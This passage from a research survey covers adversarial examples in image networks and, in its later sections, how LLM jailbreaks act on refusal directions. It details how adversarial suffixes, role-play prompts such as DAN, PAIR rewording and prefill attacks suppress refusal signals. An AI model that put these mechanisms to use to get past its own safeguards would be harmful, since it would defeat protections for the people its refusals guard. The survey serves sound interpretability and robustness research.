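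Their conclusion could fit the ImageNet result, since sorting photographs into 1,000 classes puts a ResNet-18 under much more pressure than sorting them into ten. It contradicts the simple prediction that robust networks always store fewer features, but not the mechanism itself, because $F$ measures how evenly activity is spread over features, not the angles between them. A network could store more features and still be safer if they interfered less or in less harmful directions, as the opposite pairs did in the toy models. SAEs also recover features unreliably, which limits both studies.

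Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the features that adversarial training sometimes removes to the non-robust features of the 2019 debate. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, treating the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 at every level of feature rarity tested, while ordinary networks kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

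The clean split depends heavily on the numbers Elimadi chose. The attack's length was 10% of the average input's length. Strong features dominate that average, so the attack's length comes to roughly 0.9 or more, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack several times larger than a weak feature could erase it however the network stored it, so the network loses almost nothing by dropping the feature. The networks also only had to rebuild their inputs, so there were no labels for a feature to predict. The experiment shows how losing fragile features can reduce superposition, but it doesn't show that the fragile patterns in photographs work this way.

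A more direct test would be to reduce the overlap in a real network and check whether the network becomes harder to attack. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a method of fine-tuning language models so that their activations are combinations of a few nearly orthogonal features, without losing performance on the task. It leaves open whether this also makes the models less vulnerable.

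### The objection from deep, narrow networks

Skeptics also point to the shape of networks. If narrow layers have to pack features more tightly, and tight packing makes a network vulnerable, deep networks with narrow layers should be easier to attack than shallow networks with wide ones. But in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 image networks and found that, among designs that used the same amount of computation, the deep, narrow ones were more robust.

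One reply is that the superposition account makes no such prediction. Two networks that learn the same features with the same total number of neurons might have similar amounts of superposition, however their layers divide those neurons. Skeptics answer that if a layer must carry a certain amount of information about an image, a thin layer has to carry more of it per neuron, and in Huang and colleagues' networks that extra density did not make them more vulnerable.

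The comparison by Huang and colleagues is some evidence against the claim that narrower networks are always less robust, but it is weak evidence about overlap because they measured accuracy, not how features were arranged. Depth might help a network in ways that outweigh any extra interference between features. They also trained all their networks adversarially, which changes how many features a network stores, and Bereska and colleagues found that this change depends on width. The comparison therefore doesn't show how deep and shallow networks would differ after ordinary training.

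### Neither quite a feature nor quite a bug

The attack on the pentagon acts mainly on features 3 and 5, which are real properties of the input and useful for the network to store. They aren't evidence for class 2, and they help the attacker only because of where the network placed them. The attack also combines them in a way that natural inputs would hardly ever produce. It therefore matches neither description of an adversarial perturbation from the 2019 debate, which were that it is a fragile pattern that predicts the target class or that it is an artifact of one network.

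The two accounts also differ on what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature's robustness depends on the data and the allowed changes to the input. For Stevinson and colleagues, it depends on how the network stores the feature. The same feature could be robust in a network that keeps it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile in a network that doesn't. The data still matters because it influences which arrangement training finds, so a weakness can be a side effect of compression and still appear in many networks.

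It also means that if the networks in the ensemble have similar overlaps, an attack exploiting interference could get a high ensemble score without containing any pattern that predicts the label.

The relabeling experiment is harder to explain by superposition, because a new network learned to classify clean photographs from the perturbations. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they didn't test this. In the pentagon, 28% of the attack's effect comes from real evidence (raising input 2 and lowering input 1), and a new network could learn from that part. It would learn little about clean examples of class 2 from the changes to features 3 and 5, which are absent from those examples. Interference can reduce the size of the perturbation an attack needs, but a new network can learn the right classes only if the perturbation also contains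 something that real members of the target class have.

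## Which units inside image models do attacks act on?

In the toy networks used to study superposition, researchers chose the features themselves, so they could look up which ones an attack changed. A trained image model doesn't come with a list of its features. Some researchers start from an imperceptible attack and look for the units it changes. Others first work out what the model's units respond to, then predict which inputs will fool it. These predictions have worked mainly for attacks that people can see and describe, such as a pasted object or a written word.

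### Sorting channels by how much noise they tolerate

A convolutional layer is made up of channels, each of which looks for one pattern at every position in the image. Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, sorted the channels in a network's last convolutional layer into robust and non-robust ones. They added random noise to the channels' activations $Z$ for an image, with a separate strength $\sigma_k$ for each channel $k$, and searched for the strengths that minimize

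$$-\log p(y \mid Z + \sigma \cdot \epsilon) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_k \left(\log r_k + \frac{1}{r_k} - 1\right).$$

The first term is low if the network still gives the correct label $y$ despite the noise $\sigma \cdot \epsilon$. In the second term, $r_k$ is the variance of the noise divided by the channel's natural variance. The second term is zero when the two variances are equal and rises steeply as the noise shrinks, so the search should keep noise low only in channels where the correct label depends on a precise value. The method is called an information bottleneck because noise limits how much information a channel can pass on. Kim and his coauthors called a channel robust if its noise variance ended up above the largest natural variance of any channel.

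They then classified images using only one group of channels and set the other group to zero. The table shows the results for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, after adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | All channels | Robust channels only | Non-robust channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.7% | 99.9% | 34.8% |
| One-step gradient attack | 51.3% | 99.6% | 22.8% |
| PGD | 44.7% | 99.4% | 20.6% |
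| Carlini–Wagner attack | 40.3% | 99.9% | 13.7% |

Attacks barely affect the robust channels and do great damage to the others, but this difference may not show where the network is weak. On unaltered images, the network is also 20 points more accurate with only the robust channels than with all of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger network scored 43.1% with all its channels and 96.4% with only the robust ones. Leaving channels out can't enable a network to recognize objects it couldn't recognize before. The gain more likely arises because the search for robust channels uses each image's correct label, so the choice of channels contains information about that label.

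The same problem affects the finding that non-robust channels predict the attacker's label. Kim and colleagues repeated the sorting on images that PGD had successfully attacked. The non-robust channels alone gave the attacker's label 93% to 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 64% to 66% on Tiny-ImageNet. If the sorting removes the channels that support the correct label, the remaining channels will tend to support the label the network had already chosen.

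A new attack, which adds a term that makes the loss more sensitive to one group of channels, provides better evidence. VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 27.4% when the attack targeted the non-robust group and to 35.9% when it targeted the robust group. Targeting the non-robust group did more damage in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and training method. The sorting therefore picks up a real difference between the groups, but only one of degree, since both versions of the attack did more damage here than PGD. The comparison with PGD may also be unfair, because the new attack penalizes the length of a change instead of capping the change to each pixel value.

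Kim and colleagues also generated images that strongly activate the non-robust channels of an attacked picture. These images resembled the class the network predicted after the attack, and the researchers took this as evidence that non-robust features can be recognizable to people. However, they used adversarially trained networks, whose features tend to be easier to recognize than those of ordinary networks.

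### Following a perturbation through the layers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, most of the increase in active SAE features under PGD came in the last block, which suggests a late jump rather than gradual growth. Gradual growth could also make a perturbation large. If each of ten layers made it 30% larger relative to the image's own activations, it would end up nearly 14 times as large, and no single layer would seem responsible.

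*CIFS* (2021) examines which channels near the output change under attack. In a normally trained ResNet-18, ordinary images mainly activated channels that supported the right prediction, while attacked images increased activation in channels that counted against it. After adversarial training, the two patterns were more alike, but about 150 of the 512 channels were still much more active on attacked images.

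This shows only that the channels change under attack, which is the weakest grade of evidence. Some change is unavoidable because the class scores are weighted sums of these channels, so an attack can change the label only by raising channels that favor a wrong class or lowering channels that favor the right one. It would be more useful to know which earlier features drive these channels.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might show which units attacks act on, but only if they still describe the activations accurately when the image has been attacked. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a test of this on a version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The SAEs described each layer's 768-dimensional activations using a dictionary of 49,152 features. The researchers replaced the activations of one layer at a time with the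 SAE's reconstruction, then had the model classify ordinary, attacked and randomly noisy photographs. The attacks, which could change each pixel value by at most about 5/255, still fooled the model most of the time. The reconstruction therefore keeps most of what makes the attacks work, though it may filter out some. Researchers would still need to change individual features to find out which ones matter.

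### Pasting a baseball onto a whale

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) used an image classifier's features to design new attacks. The classifier, InceptionV1, sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They ran a million images through it and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these on a flat map with similar activations close together, divided the map into a grid, and averaged the activations in each cell. For each cell, they then used an optimizer to generate an image that would produce roughly the average activations.

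To compare related classes, they also estimated how much each set of activations $h$ supports a class $c$ by multiplying the activations by the rate at which the class score rises with them, $h \cdot \nabla_h \text{logit}_c$. The picture of one feature that favored "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked partly like a baseball. The network seemed to use the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and pasting a larger one changed it to "baseball".

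Another comparison suggested that the network recognized a scuba diver's air tank with its detectors for steam locomotives, so Carter and colleagues added something resembling the locomotive feature to a picture of a snorkeler. They also added noodles to a frying pan to make the network call it a wok. The noodles lowered the original class score less than the other patches did. The researchers suspected that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans.

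They then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches produced the intended label in about two-fifths of the images, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, because just covering part of a whale might change the label.

Carter and colleagues predicted the attack from the features before anyone had seen it work, which is the most demanding grade of diagnosis. The success rates are modest, and the researchers note that patches made by an optimizer are far more reliable. They tested only one network, and for many pairs of classes the features suggested no patch. The experiment also doesn't isolate the shared detector, because a baseball activates many other features.

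### Neurons that respond to a thing and its written name

CLIP has another kind of shared detector, neurons that respond to the same subject in different forms. OpenAI trained CLIP's image network and text network together on pictures and captions from the internet. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in the image network that responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, and to a picture of the word "spider". In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, the researchers judged that 76% were interpretable and another 18% responded to several unrelated things.

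If a neuron responds to both a word and the thing it names, an attacker should be able to use the word in place of the thing. OpenAI gives the example of a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". Writing that string over a picture of a dog can make the model label the dog "piggy bank". Putting handwritten paper labels on real objects often works too.

To measure the attack's success, Goh and colleagues wrote each text at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features. Before the attack, the classifier had labeled 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

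| Written text | Intended class | How they found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | From a neuron | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | From a search of class names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | From a neuron | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | From a neuron | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Finding text that fooled the model did not always require studying its neurons. A simple search through short class names also found texts that worked, including "rifle", "pizza" and "iPod", and someone who knew that the model could read might have tried "meow" for a cat. The best evidence for the neuron-based explanation is therefore "$$$", which names no class and had the lowest success rate in the table. The results don't show how much of the effect passes through any one neuron.

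The weakness goes beyond the first CLIP models. *SCAM* (2025), a collection of photographs of real objects with misleading words, extends the test to chatbots that accept images. It describes the problem as models relying more on the text in an image than on the rest of the image.

### Removing the effect of the written word

A later experiment tested whether intervening inside the model could undo this attack. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the connections that carry the written word through a vision transformer from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and processing blocks called MLPs. Each edge represents what one component contributes to the input of a later one.

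They compared pairs of images that differed only in a misleading word written on one of them. Starting with the labeled image, they replaced the contribution along one edge with its value from the unlabeled image. If the score for the misleading class hardly changed, they discarded the edge and moved on to the next. The remaining edges formed a circuit, a small part of the network that was enough to reproduce the error. They did this for 13 attack words.

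For each component in the circuit, they calculated a direction $v$, the average difference between its normalized activations with and without the word. They then removed that direction from the activations $h$ while the model ran:

$$h' = h - \alpha \,\max(0, c)\, v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $c$ measures how far the activations point along $v$, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The intervention doesn't change activations that point away from $v$. The table gives ImageNet results before and after the intervention for three styles of added text.

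| Style of text | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Bezel | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

For large and small text, the intervention restored about two-thirds of the accuracy that the attack had removed and lowered accuracy on clean images by little more than one percentage point. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. This comes close to the reversal test described earlier, in which undoing a change restores the right answer without disturbing much else. The bezel result is less convincing because accuracy on clean images fell by seven points.

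Intervening only in early layers was often enough, so the word seems to follow an identifiable path well before the last layer, where Goh and colleagues found their neurons. *Dyslexify* also traces the weakness to a circuit, a set of attention heads that it removes as a defense.

The circuit may be only one of several that would work. When Żukowska and colleagues looked for circuits that recognize ordinary classes, different samples of images gave different circuits for the same class. Two such circuits typically shared 60% to 80% of their combined edges.

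Another test used circuits found from ordinary photographs of weapons. The attack inserted danger-related words into captions so that a search would return the wrong match. Suppressing any of three weapon circuits cut the rate of these errors from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7%, while ordinary search results stayed about as good. The result is more impressive because the circuits did not come from examples of this attack. But suppressing them might make the model worse at recognizing weapons, which could lead it to match fewer pictures to words about danger even if the attack doesn't depend on those circuits.

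### Do people see what the network responds to?

A visible pattern can be misleading if the network is responding to something else in the same patch. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, devised a way to check. They attacked a ResNet-50 with patches made by an image generator. Instead of changing pixels directly, they adjusted the generator's internal activations by an amount $\delta$ to minimize

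$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[L(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{target}}) + L_{\text{reg}}\big].$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, and $A$ inserts the patch into image $x$ at location $l$ after a distortion $t$, such as blur or rotation. Averaging makes a single patch work across many images and positions. $L_{\text{reg}}$ discourages fine, noisy patterns, and optional terms make the patch look like something other than the target class.

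The patches covered one-sixteenth of the image. The researchers printed the ten best of 100 and photographed each next to nine household objects. The network's average confidence in the target class was 0.31, with wide variation. When they instead digitally pasted ordinary pictures of the target class into images, the average was 0.0024.

An ordinary pixel patch designed to make the network classify bees as flies looked like fine texture with no clear objects. The generator's patch for the same task showed colored circles, which suggested that the network would classify a bee with colorful balls as a fly. To test this, Casper and his coauthors pasted a natural photograph of a traffic light next to a bee. The network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly". No optimizer had altered the photograph, so it couldn't contain a hidden pattern designed to fool the network. In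 a similar test, a blue object made the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one.

These examples are selected successes. For most of the attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural patches and showed the six images, out of 50, where the patch worked best. They called this part of the work a proof of concept.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) then automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. For each pair of classes, their method makes ten synthetic patches and records the activations they produce in the network's next-to-last layer. It compares these with the activations for 265,457 natural images, discarding images that the network already associates with the target class. It then tests the 300 closest matches and keeps the best ten. The method reproduced all nine earlier ImageNet attacks of this kind that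 the researchers knew of.

They next tested 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural patches selected, 6.9% fooled the network at least half the time. They also cut patches from the center of real target-class photographs and selected them in the same way, and 10.4% of these did so. Patches of other objects therefore usually worked less well than patches of the target itself.

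Even readable attacks don't all have the same cause. Cats caused the network to label envelopes as cartons, which the researchers attributed to a bias in the dataset. But the network also confused black and white birds with killer whales and parallel lines with spatulas, which they attributed to the way it represented images internally.

Natural patches mostly failed when the classes were unrelated. Across 100 pairs of a clothing item and a traffic-related object, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the images, while only one of 1,000 natural patches did. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) likewise describes such attacks as possible but harder. The search may have missed better natural patches, or the synthetic ones may depend on details that natural objects lack. In the second case, people can recognize what a patch shows while much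 of its effect comes from details they don't notice.

### Why noise is harder to trace

Both noise and readable attacks can exploit patterns learned from the data or features that the network represents in similar ways. Noise may even use small pieces of the same visible features, as Springer and colleagues proposed. But readable attacks are easier to test with natural objects. Someone who suspects that a network confuses stitching with teeth can paste in a baseball, while there is no obvious object to try for a perturbation that looks like static.

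Written words also suit the circuit method because the same word appears in many pictures. Averaging over those pictures should cancel most of their differences and leave a common direction. PGD, by contrast, makes a new perturbation for every picture, and two perturbations aimed at the same class may use different combinations of features. Averaging them could miss much of what makes either one work.

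If the effect is spread over many overlapping features, as in the superposition account, restoring one of them would barely change the output. Restoring enough of them to recover the right label could amount to replacing the attacked image's activations with the original's, which would correct the label whatever caused the error. A more informative test would select a small set of features using some attacks, then restore only those features under new attacks, with random sets of the same size as a control. A good first case would be a single perturbation optimized to work on many pictures, because it stays the same from picture to picture, like a written word.

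## Do jailbreaks work by suppressing a refusal direction?

Some adversarial suffixes work on many different requests, so researchers can trace a single fixed attack, as they can with written words that fool image models. Jailbreaks also have an obvious target, because almost all of them have to stop the model from refusing. If one direction in a language model's activations controls refusal, very different jailbreaks might all work by reducing activation along it. The evidence for this is strongest for suffixes. Other jailbreaks vary more, and refusal doesn't seem to depend on a single direction.

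### How researchers measure refusal

When a user sends a request to a chat model, the software adds a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the message and the start of the answer. By the time the model processes these tokens, it has read the whole request but hasn't written anything. Researchers usually record the activations at one of them, for $n$ harmful requests and $m$ harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other:

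$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}.$$

Averaging should cancel most of what is specific to each request, such as its topic, and leave what separates the two sets. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used only 32 requests of each kind and chose the layer and token by testing on separate prompts.

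Researchers then score a new prompt with activations $a$ in one of two ways:

$$\text{projection} = \frac{a^{\top}v}{\|v\|}, \qquad \text{cosine similarity} = \frac{a^{\top}v}{\|a\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The projection measures how far the activations extend along the refusal direction, and the cosine similarity measures how closely they align with it. Suppose the refusal direction is the first of two axes and a harmful request has activations $(4, 1)$. An attack that moves them to $(2, 1)$ halves the projection, while one that moves them to $(4, 5)$ leaves the projection at 4 but lowers the cosine similarity from 0.97 to 0.62. A lower cosine similarity can therefore mean that the attack added unrelated activity without changing the refusal signal. The added activity may still weaken the signal's effect, since language models usually rescale activations before the next step uses them.

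The prompts used to find a direction also affect what it represents. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares requests that the model refused with requests that it didn't, instead of harmful requests with harmless ones. If a model refuses most harmful requests and few harmless ones, the two comparisons use nearly the same groups, so either could find a direction that represents harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both.

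### The case for a single direction

Arditi and colleagues started this line of work in 2024 with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found a single refusal direction in each. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removal did little damage to most other abilities, though it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues repeated the removal on Gemma 2 9B, and its TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 52.8.

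These interventions don't involve a jailbreak, so Arditi and colleagues also examined adversarial suffixes, and found that they suppress the direction.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison on four models. Harmful requests without a suffix had the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Adding the three least successful suffixes lowered it only slightly, while the three most successful lowered it greatly. A change under attack is the weakest grade of evidence, but it is more convincing when the change is larger for attacks that work.

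### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated two things that the refusal direction might represent, the harmfulness of a request and the model's refusal to answer it. It examined harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, and checked whether their activations resembled those of refused harmful requests or those of answered harmless ones.

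How the activations grouped depended on the token position. At the last token of the user's text, they grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests. At the last of the fixed tokens that follow, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the same request resembled harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues examined these two positions because models refused far less often without the fixed tokens, which suggested that refusal forms there.

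The averages at the last token of the user's text give a separate harmfulness direction. Steering along it also makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

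A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that "No" isn't a refusal here, because a model that refused would decline to answer the question. The researchers replied that the direction is named for its effect, which is mostly to make the model produce the words it uses to refuse, and that "No" can be one of those words. This reply weakens the evidence from the refusal direction. If that direction promotes "No", the answer would stay "No" whether or not the model's judgment had changed. The evidence from the harmfulness direction is stronger, because it produced "Certainly", and a general push toward refusal should do the opposite.

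Jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, but with some kinds of jailbreak, the harmfulness signal still clearly marked the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left its harmfulness signal almost unchanged. Some jailbreaks may therefore succeed even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

### One refusal direction or several

Subtracting averages produces exactly one direction, so it cannot show whether there are others. Wollschläger and colleagues instead searched for directions with gradient descent. A direction qualified if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and removing it stopped refusals while leaving answers to harmless requests mostly unchanged.

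They found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone consists of every combination

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are directions at right angles to one another. With $N = 2$, it is the quarter-plane between two perpendicular arrows. The weights $\lambda_i$ can't be negative because the opposite of a refusal direction would work against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, testing 256 random directions from each cone. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and this happened faster in smaller models.

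If refusal works this way, a single projection could miss some attacks, because a jailbreak might lower the activation along $b_1$ and leave $b_2$ unchanged, or the reverse. But perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers can mix them. In the experiments, removing a direction perpendicular to the usual one made the activations in later layers point less along the usual one, and removing the usual one made them point less along the perpendicular one.

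They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions count as representationally independent if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged in every layer examined. Several directions approximately met this condition and still controlled refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect than the ones before it. In Gemma 2 2B, their effects added up with diminishing returns, which fits the idea that they are different parts of the refusal mechanism.

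An optimizer may find directions that can control a model's output but that no prompt ever changes. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions. They found some, which shows that text can suppress it, and these suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. The test doesn't show that ordinary jailbreaks suppress it too, because the researchers optimized the suffixes for this effect. The researchers also trained all the directions toward the same example responses, which they had generated using the usual refusal direction, so the directions may be less distinct than they look.

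Joad and colleagues measured a separate direction for each of 11 reasons for refusing, including hate speech, incomplete questions, and requests that treat the model as a person. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles. Yet steering along any of the 11 had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction instead affected the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information.

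Overlap could explain part of this. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, pushing along one also pushes half as far along the other, and a strong enough push along either could trigger whatever they share. Removing the safety direction revealed more of a difference. Refusals of harmful requests largely disappeared, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. A single direction thus seems to be a good approximation for safety refusals, which are the ones jailbreaks target, but not for refusal in general.

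### Comparing types of jailbreak

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared jailbreaks as different as role-playing prompts, requests for poems and adversarial suffixes. For each type, they averaged the difference between a request's activations with and without the jailbreak across requests, and called the result a jailbreak vector. The activation changes for individual requests clustered by jailbreak type, even for suffixes, where each request had its own meaningless string.

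The vectors for different jailbreak types were also similar to one another, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. The 2026 version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* includes two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translating requests into Italian, which hadn't worked as a jailbreak. Both were much less similar to the vectors for successful jailbreaks.

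Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery then subtracted the vector for one jailbreak type while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded. They repeated this with random vectors of the same length, and with jailbreak vectors from which they had removed the component along a harmfulness direction. The table gives the average share of jailbreaks that still worked.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without its harmfulness part | Random vector |
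|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak usually stopped the other types too, and this was also true of the vector from meaningless suffixes. Removing a vector's harmfulness component made it much less effective in every model except MPT, but it still did better than a random vector. The researchers concluded that most types share a mechanism, and that suppressing harmfulness is a central part of it but not the only part.

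Part of this result may come from a general push toward refusal. In most of the models, the jailbreak vectors point away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activations toward harmfulness. The researchers had confirmed that adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse harmless questions. Qwen, where the reversal was almost complete, also lost 16 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The Vicuna models lost at most 2.8 points, so they are better evidence for a shared mechanism.

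It is also unclear whether jailbreaks lowered harmfulness or refusal in this experiment. The harmfulness direction came from the token that marks the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the coming refusal. When Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery measured harmfulness over all the tokens in the request instead, jailbreaks lowered it less in every model but MPT. With either measurement, a larger drop did not reliably mean a more successful jailbreak. Distracting instructions and poems lowered harmfulness most but were not the most successful jailbreaks, while a prompt that gave Qwen an evil persona lowered it less and succeeded 96% of the time.

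*HARC* (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal signals separately for three attacks. DAN, a hand-written role-playing prompt, lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which rewrites a request as a programming task, lowered both. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, made the harmfulness signal negative but raised the refusal signal. At least one kind of jailbreak can therefore succeed without suppressing the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. PAIR's rewording might also make some requests milder, in which case a lower harmfulness signal would be partly correct.

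Timing also seems to matter. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong once the model had started to answer, but it kept answering. *HARC*'s explanation is that the prompt had already committed the model to complying.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) applied the reversal test to the prefill jailbreak, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. In two models, restoring the harmfulness direction brought back refusal 34 and 17 percentage points more often than a random change of the same size, without disturbing harmless requests, but the random change accounted for a third to a half of the total effect. Replacing the activations entirely brought back refusal every time, even when the new activations came from a harmless prompt, which shouldn't contain a signal to refuse. Simply adding the direction, at four layers and three strengths, never restored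 refusal selectively.

Random vectors also stopped between 15% and 43% of jailbreaks in Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's experiment. Many jailbreaks seem fragile enough that almost any disturbance to the model can stop them.

### How suffixes crowd out the request

A chat model's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a suffix added after the request can't change what the model computed while reading the request. It can only affect how the model uses that information later, when it prepares to answer.

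Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, looked for where this happens. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and tried them on 741 requests. Although each suffix was optimized for a single harmful request, most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. The attack almost always failed when they blocked attention to the fixed tokens just before the answer, but only occasionally when they blocked other routes. The suffix's effect on those fixed tokens goes beyond making the model begin with a word like "Sure", because when the researchers supplied a compliant opening, blocking the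 route still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

They also tested whether this route was enough by itself to make an attack work. They used 300 pairs of prompts that made the same request, where one prompt succeeded and the other failed. In each pair, they copied what attention had delivered to the fixed tokens in the successful prompt into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then worked. Together, the two tests are strong evidence of where suffixes act, but not of what they change there.

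To measure how much the suffix contributes, the researchers used the fact that attention's output at a token is a sum of contributions from that token and earlier ones. If $Y$ is the total output at the last token before the answer and $Y_S$ is the part that comes from a group of tokens $S$, the group's dominance score is

$$D_S = \frac{Y_S^{\top}\,Y}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, if $Y = (4, 0)$ and the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$, its score is $12/16 = 0.75$, which leaves 0.25 for the request and everything else. In the upper half of the model's layers, optimized suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including random strings, instructions about style and hand-written jailbreaks. In one example about building a bomb, the request's contribution gradually vanished after the seventh layer.

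Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance scores. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation at layer 20 was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. The first and last layers showed no such correlation. The correlation persisted when the researchers looked only at attempts that the model had refused, so high dominance isn't merely a consequence of success, and it can't be sufficient for success either.

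The request's shrinking contribution suggests that suffixes lower the refusal signal by crowding out the request, so that less evidence of harm reaches the tokens where refusal forms. Suffixes could instead lower the signal by adding activity that points against the refusal direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of the suffix's contribution but left its relation to the refusal direction for later work. They also did most of the analysis on one small model and one method of finding suffixes.

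### What predicts transfer

If suppressing the refusal direction is what makes a suffix work, the amount of suppression should help predict which requests it works on. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful requests and 100 suffixes optimized for each, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations for each of four models, and related success to three measurements:

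- the request's alignment with the refusal direction before adding a suffix, $a_{\text{request}}^{\top}v$;
- the suffix push, $a_{\text{request}}^{\top}v - a_{\text{with suffix}}^{\top}v$, which is the amount by which the suffix lowers that alignment;
- the orthogonal shift, which is the length of the change at right angles to the refusal direction.

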